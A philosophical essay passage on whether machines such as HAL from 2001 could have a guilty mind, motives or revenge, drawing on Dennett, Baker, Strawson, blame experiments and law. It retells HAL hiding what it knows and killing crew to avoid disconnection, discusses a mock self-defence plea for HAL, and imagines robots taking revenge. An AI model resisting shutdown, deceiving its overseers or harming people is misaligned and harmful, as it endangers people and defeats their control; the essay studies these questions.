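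In the film, HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips through the window. When Frank goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses a pod to kill him. While Dave is out recovering the body, HAL turns off the life support of the three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Dave back in. Dave gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units while HAL tells him it is afraid.

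HAL shows every outward sign of a motive. It learns what the two men intend, hides that it knows, and waits until one of them is vulnerable. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), an essay first published in the 1990s, Dennett considered whether this would make HAL guilty.

### Why Deep Blue could not be guilty

To convict someone of murder, a prosecutor must show *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. The definition Dennett uses lists purpose, belief, and negligence as culpable states, though negligence need not be a mental state. In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm in a Japanese factory pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. This was not murder, because the robot had no purpose or belief that could make it murder.

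A guilty mind does not require anger or remorse. Courts do not excuse murderers for being cold-blooded, and Dennett remarks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have one. A robot's lack of anger would therefore not be enough to clear it.

Dennett thinks that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue already had simple versions of purpose and belief, which made it an intentional system. In a 1996 game, while the world champion Garry Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn. The grandmasters watching would not have dared to try this. Deep Blue won the game, and Dennett insists that its programmers did not, because none of them found the winning moves. Their role was like that of Kasparov's teachers and parents, who deserve congratulations for his going on to win the match but did not beat Deep Blue themselves.

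Deep Blue can't do anything morally wrong on a chessboard, because it has no way to cheat. Someone might blame a grandmaster for winning a game that she should have lost to save a life, but that blame can't apply to Deep Blue, which has no information about lives. It also can't examine its own habits. It avoids searching the same line of play twice only because its programmers built it to, and it could not discuss or criticise that policy.

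### Beliefs about beliefs

Deep Blue lacks what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, the capacity to have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. "I have been too quick to trust my judgement about pawns" is a belief of this kind, while "The pawn is undefended" is only a belief about the board. Dennett considers this capacity necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. An agent that has it can notice that it has a bad policy and change it.

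HAL appears able to reflect on its own states of mind. It says that it has never seen anything quite like the antenna fault, and it complains of suspicions that it can't put out of its mind. While Dave is disconnecting it, HAL tells him that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett points out that anything able to say this sincerely could also say it insincerely.

Sentences like these are weaker evidence now than they were in the 1990s. Dennett expected that a machine would need years of learning in a body before it could talk as HAL does, and he thought the most promising candidate was Cog, a humanoid robot then being built at MIT. Language models instead learned to talk fluently from text, and Rathbun's confident remarks about itself were unreliable.

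Revenge depends on beliefs about other people's minds, because an avenger usually has to think that whoever injured him meant it or didn't care. HAL can clearly form such beliefs, since its plan to kill Frank depends on Frank not knowing that HAL has discovered his plan to disconnect it.

### HAL's excuses

Dennett argues that something like HAL could be responsible for its actions, then considers whether it had an excuse. One possibility is insanity, unless HAL's talk of feelings is only a stock of ready-made phrases, in which case it has no emotions that could go wrong. But its designers may have given it states that redirect its attention and change its priorities, as emotions do in people. A damaged chip or the stress of the mission could then have unbalanced it. Clarke writes that a conflict between truth and "concealment of truth" was slowly destroying HAL. If so, Dennett would accept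 a plea of diminished responsibility. A robot that had been shot would have a stronger case, since the bullet might have destroyed whatever normally restrained it.

Another possible excuse is brainwashing, because HAL's makers trained it for the mission. Dennett's test is whether an agent can still be moved by reasons, including new evidence. This resembles Anscombe's point that an avenger's reason is open to correction. By Dennett's test, a robot is a better candidate for blame if it would call off its attack on learning that it had the wrong man than if nothing could stop it.

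Dennett also considers duress, where a person has an overwhelmingly good reason to do harm, such as killing in self-defence. Speaking as HAL's imaginary lawyer, he argues that disconnecting it was assault but not murder, because Dave removed the memory units without smashing them. But HAL might not have known that it could be switched on again. In the novel it expects "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness", and Dennett thinks this expectation might justify killing in self-defence. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it.

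This defence works better for Frank's killing than for the others. The three hibernating crew members hadn't threatened anyone and couldn't have disconnected HAL in their sleep. HAL's only possible motives for killing them were to prevent what they might do after waking, or to finish the mission without them. Even in Frank's case, HAL could have tried to talk the astronauts out of their plan before killing him.

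### Turning the story into revenge

HAL hid its intentions and meant to leave nobody alive on board, so it wasn't trying to deter anyone. It wasn't taking revenge either, as Clarke writes that it would protect itself "without rancor" but also without pity. Killing Frank wasn't retaliation in the strict sense, because Frank had only planned to harm HAL.

A few changes to the story would turn HAL's killing of Frank into revenge. Suppose that Frank disconnects HAL for a month and permanently destroys some of its memories. Mission control has HAL switched back on and seals the room so that nobody can disconnect it again. The mission is over, and HAL knows that engineers will scrap it when the ship gets home, whatever it does. When Frank goes outside, HAL tells him over the radio that this is for the memories, then rams him with a pod, wrecking one of its own cameras. It leaves everyone else alone.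 If Dave had destroyed the memories while Frank tried to stop him, and HAL had learned this in time, it would have let Frank back in.

The radio message is a realistic detail. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018), which is about people taking revenge on machines, cites a study in which victims found revenge satisfying when the offender understood why he was suffering.

The six questions separate the two versions of HAL clearly.

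| Question | HAL in the film | HAL in the changed story |
|---|---|---|
| Is the damage bad for it, and done by someone? | It fears disconnection and knows who is planning it, but nobody has harmed it yet. | Yes. It has lost memories and blames Frank. |
| Does it keep a record of who did it? | Yes. It knows what both men said. | Yes, and new evidence would change its target. |
| Is the response aimed at that one? | Only partly. It also kills three people who were asleep. | Yes. It spares everyone else. |
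| Does it find other means when blocked? | Yes. It uses a pod, the life support and the doors. | It has the same abilities but doesn't need them. |
| Does it respond with nothing to gain later? | No. It is protecting itself and the mission. | Yes, and at a cost to itself. |
| Does "it wants revenge" predict anything extra? | No. It wrongly predicts that HAL will spare the sleepers. | Yes. Neither its job nor a wish to survive predicts the killing. |

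The vengeful HAL presumably also has the concept of revenge, which Stainton requires. A sceptic could still object that no machine can have a motive of its own, or that this HAL doesn't resent what Frank did.

### Whether a machine can act of its own accord

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act at all. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out her reasoning. An agent must be able to form intentions, which means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing it. That requires a first-person perspective, which Baker thought a program could never have. A program transforms data according to rules, and someone can know any number of facts about a person without realising that he is that person. Oedipus, for example, can demand that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he is the killer. Baker concluded that computers "cannot be malevolent",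 which would make a vengeful HAL impossible.

Berkich replies, without claiming that robots are conscious, that Baker demands too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing might well be eaten. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, in which the belief that helps to cause the act has to be about the agent, but the agent need not think of itself as "I". Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone, without any concept of itself.

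Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car whose route depends on notches somebody cut in a disk. But a robot can learn things about its surroundings that no programmer told it. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and chose their own routes. Berkich says that in doing so they formed intentions "of the crudest sort", though he admits that nobody has yet shown that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

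Berkich's reply works for choosing a route, but to avenge its own injury, a robot must also know that it was the one injured. Suppose a robot finds footage of a man shooting robot number 7 but doesn't know that it is itself number 7. It might pursue the man under a general rule about vandals, but it couldn't be avenging an injury to itself. An engineer could fix this by linking "number 7" in the robot's records to the body that its software controls. Berkich would say that such self-representation doesn't require consciousness. Baker would probably say that the robot had only learned one more fact about number 7.

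Thomas Powers defended machine agency in "On the Moral Agency of Computers" (2013), arguing that computers can have internal states that cause their acts. He rejected using the intentional stance only as a tool for prediction. An engineer could test his claim by deleting a state and checking whether the computer's acts change, though the result would not satisfy Searle.

Unlike the commander with the mortar, HAL's makers had no grudge of their own, so if anyone had a motive for revenge on Frank, it was HAL.

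### What it would take to resent a bullet

Rosebury's definition of revenge also requires resentment, which the British philosopher P. F. Strawson described in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) as a response to the ill will or indifference someone shows towards oneself. If someone steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they slipped or did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt. You will usually stop resenting them if you learn that they slipped. You may also stop if you learn that they are a small child or seriously deranged, since you no longer expect from them the regard you expect from most adults.

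Three people might each shoot a robot in the leg: a hunter who mistakes it for a deer, a four-year-old who has found a gun, and a man who despises robots. The damage would be the same each time, but a robot capable of resentment would hold only the last shot against the shooter. To do so, it would need beliefs about what each person thought and wanted.

The robot would also have to care what people think of it. Otherwise, the man's contempt would only help it predict who might shoot again. This caring is the hardest part to build. A robot controlled by a language model could probably tell the three cases apart from a description, but that wouldn't show that the contempt mattered to it.

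In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley proposes that military robots should have "machine guilt", which would represent that the robot had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would use this to change how it acts in future. He thinks this could work without any unpleasant feeling. An engineer could build "machine resentment" in a similar way. The robot would record who had wronged it, estimate that person's ill will, and be hostile towards them until they apologised.

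Such a state might motivate the weapon that the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined in 2007, in an example Cogley quotes. The weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, possibly to avenge the "deaths" of its robot comrades. Whether it would resent those deaths depends on whether resentment must be felt. Cogley leaves the same question about guilt open, because his robots need only a state that functions as guilt does. For Strawson, resentment is a feeling as well as a judgement, so someone who coolly noted an insult and adjusted his behaviour would not resent it.

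### Whether people see a guilty mind

Jurors might ascribe a guilty mind to a robot whatever philosophers decide. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people do this, using 513 participants in the United States. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions varied in whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anyone became ill. Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

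Participants considered the act about equally wrong whether a man, a company or a robot did it, and generally ascribed similar knowledge and desires to all three. They blamed the robot somewhat less, especially when people became ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there is real harm, people want to find a human to hold responsible. But blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot.

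The researchers also checked whether people meant "knew" literally. Participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had the information, and that Jarvis was aware. They didn't favour the more cautious wordings for the robot. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really ascribe knowledge to robots. However, half of the participants had read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so they may have agreed that the robot knew only because they remembered the story.

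The ratings of desire are more informative because the story did not mention what Jarvis wanted. In every version, participants on average disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. The experiment therefore shows that people will ascribe something like recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) to a robot, but not that they will ascribe a wish to hurt anyone.

In a related experiment with 347 participants, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied the sophistication of the robot, Jarvis. Every version was aware of a 20 per cent chance of pollution. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "human health". A more advanced version understood pollution and health, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions; it had learned "distress", for example, by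 associating it with a low battery.

Participants found the two advanced robots much more reckless and blameworthy than the simplest one, but whether a robot had emotions made no significant difference, which fits Dennett's remark about Spock. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot needs some understanding of other minds before people will blame it. But the robots with this understanding also had the concepts of pollution and health, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

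Later studies also find that people will blame machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, report that blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and that the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 26 per cent of participants' explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy. Findings differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

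### Where the law looks for a motive

Criminal courts try people and companies, and they are usually more concerned with intention than with motive. A man who deliberately kills for revenge and a man who deliberately kills for an inheritance are both murderers. Motive can help a prosecutor prove who committed the crime, and it may affect the sentence. Occasionally a statute mentions revenge. In England and Wales, a killer who lost self-control may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, but the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 rules this out if he acted in "a considered desire for revenge".

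When a company is on trial, courts generally look for the guilty mind in the people who acted for it. That approach would be little help with the vengeful HAL, because nobody at the company that made it wanted Frank dead. A prosecutor would more likely accuse the makers of negligence and argue that they should have foreseen what HAL might do.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, likewise say that the creators and users of a harmful AI would currently be liable, either because the AI counts as a tool or because the harm resulted from their decision to use it. They cite a 2024 civil case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. Some legal scholars would also punish the AI itself, but others think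 this would cost too much or let companies shift the blame.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law can give legal effect to a machine's intentions without treating the machine as a person or as conscious, and without relieving people of responsibility. They distinguish several uses of intent in law, including deciding whether someone has agreed to something, assigning blame, and establishing what harm someone should have foreseen.

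For a robot that has been shot, foreseeability may matter most. Suppose a security robot's log shows that it has identified the man who shot it, found out where he lives and planned to go there. If the owner reads the log and leaves the robot switched on, a court could treat the plan as evidence against the owner without deciding whether the robot resented being shot.
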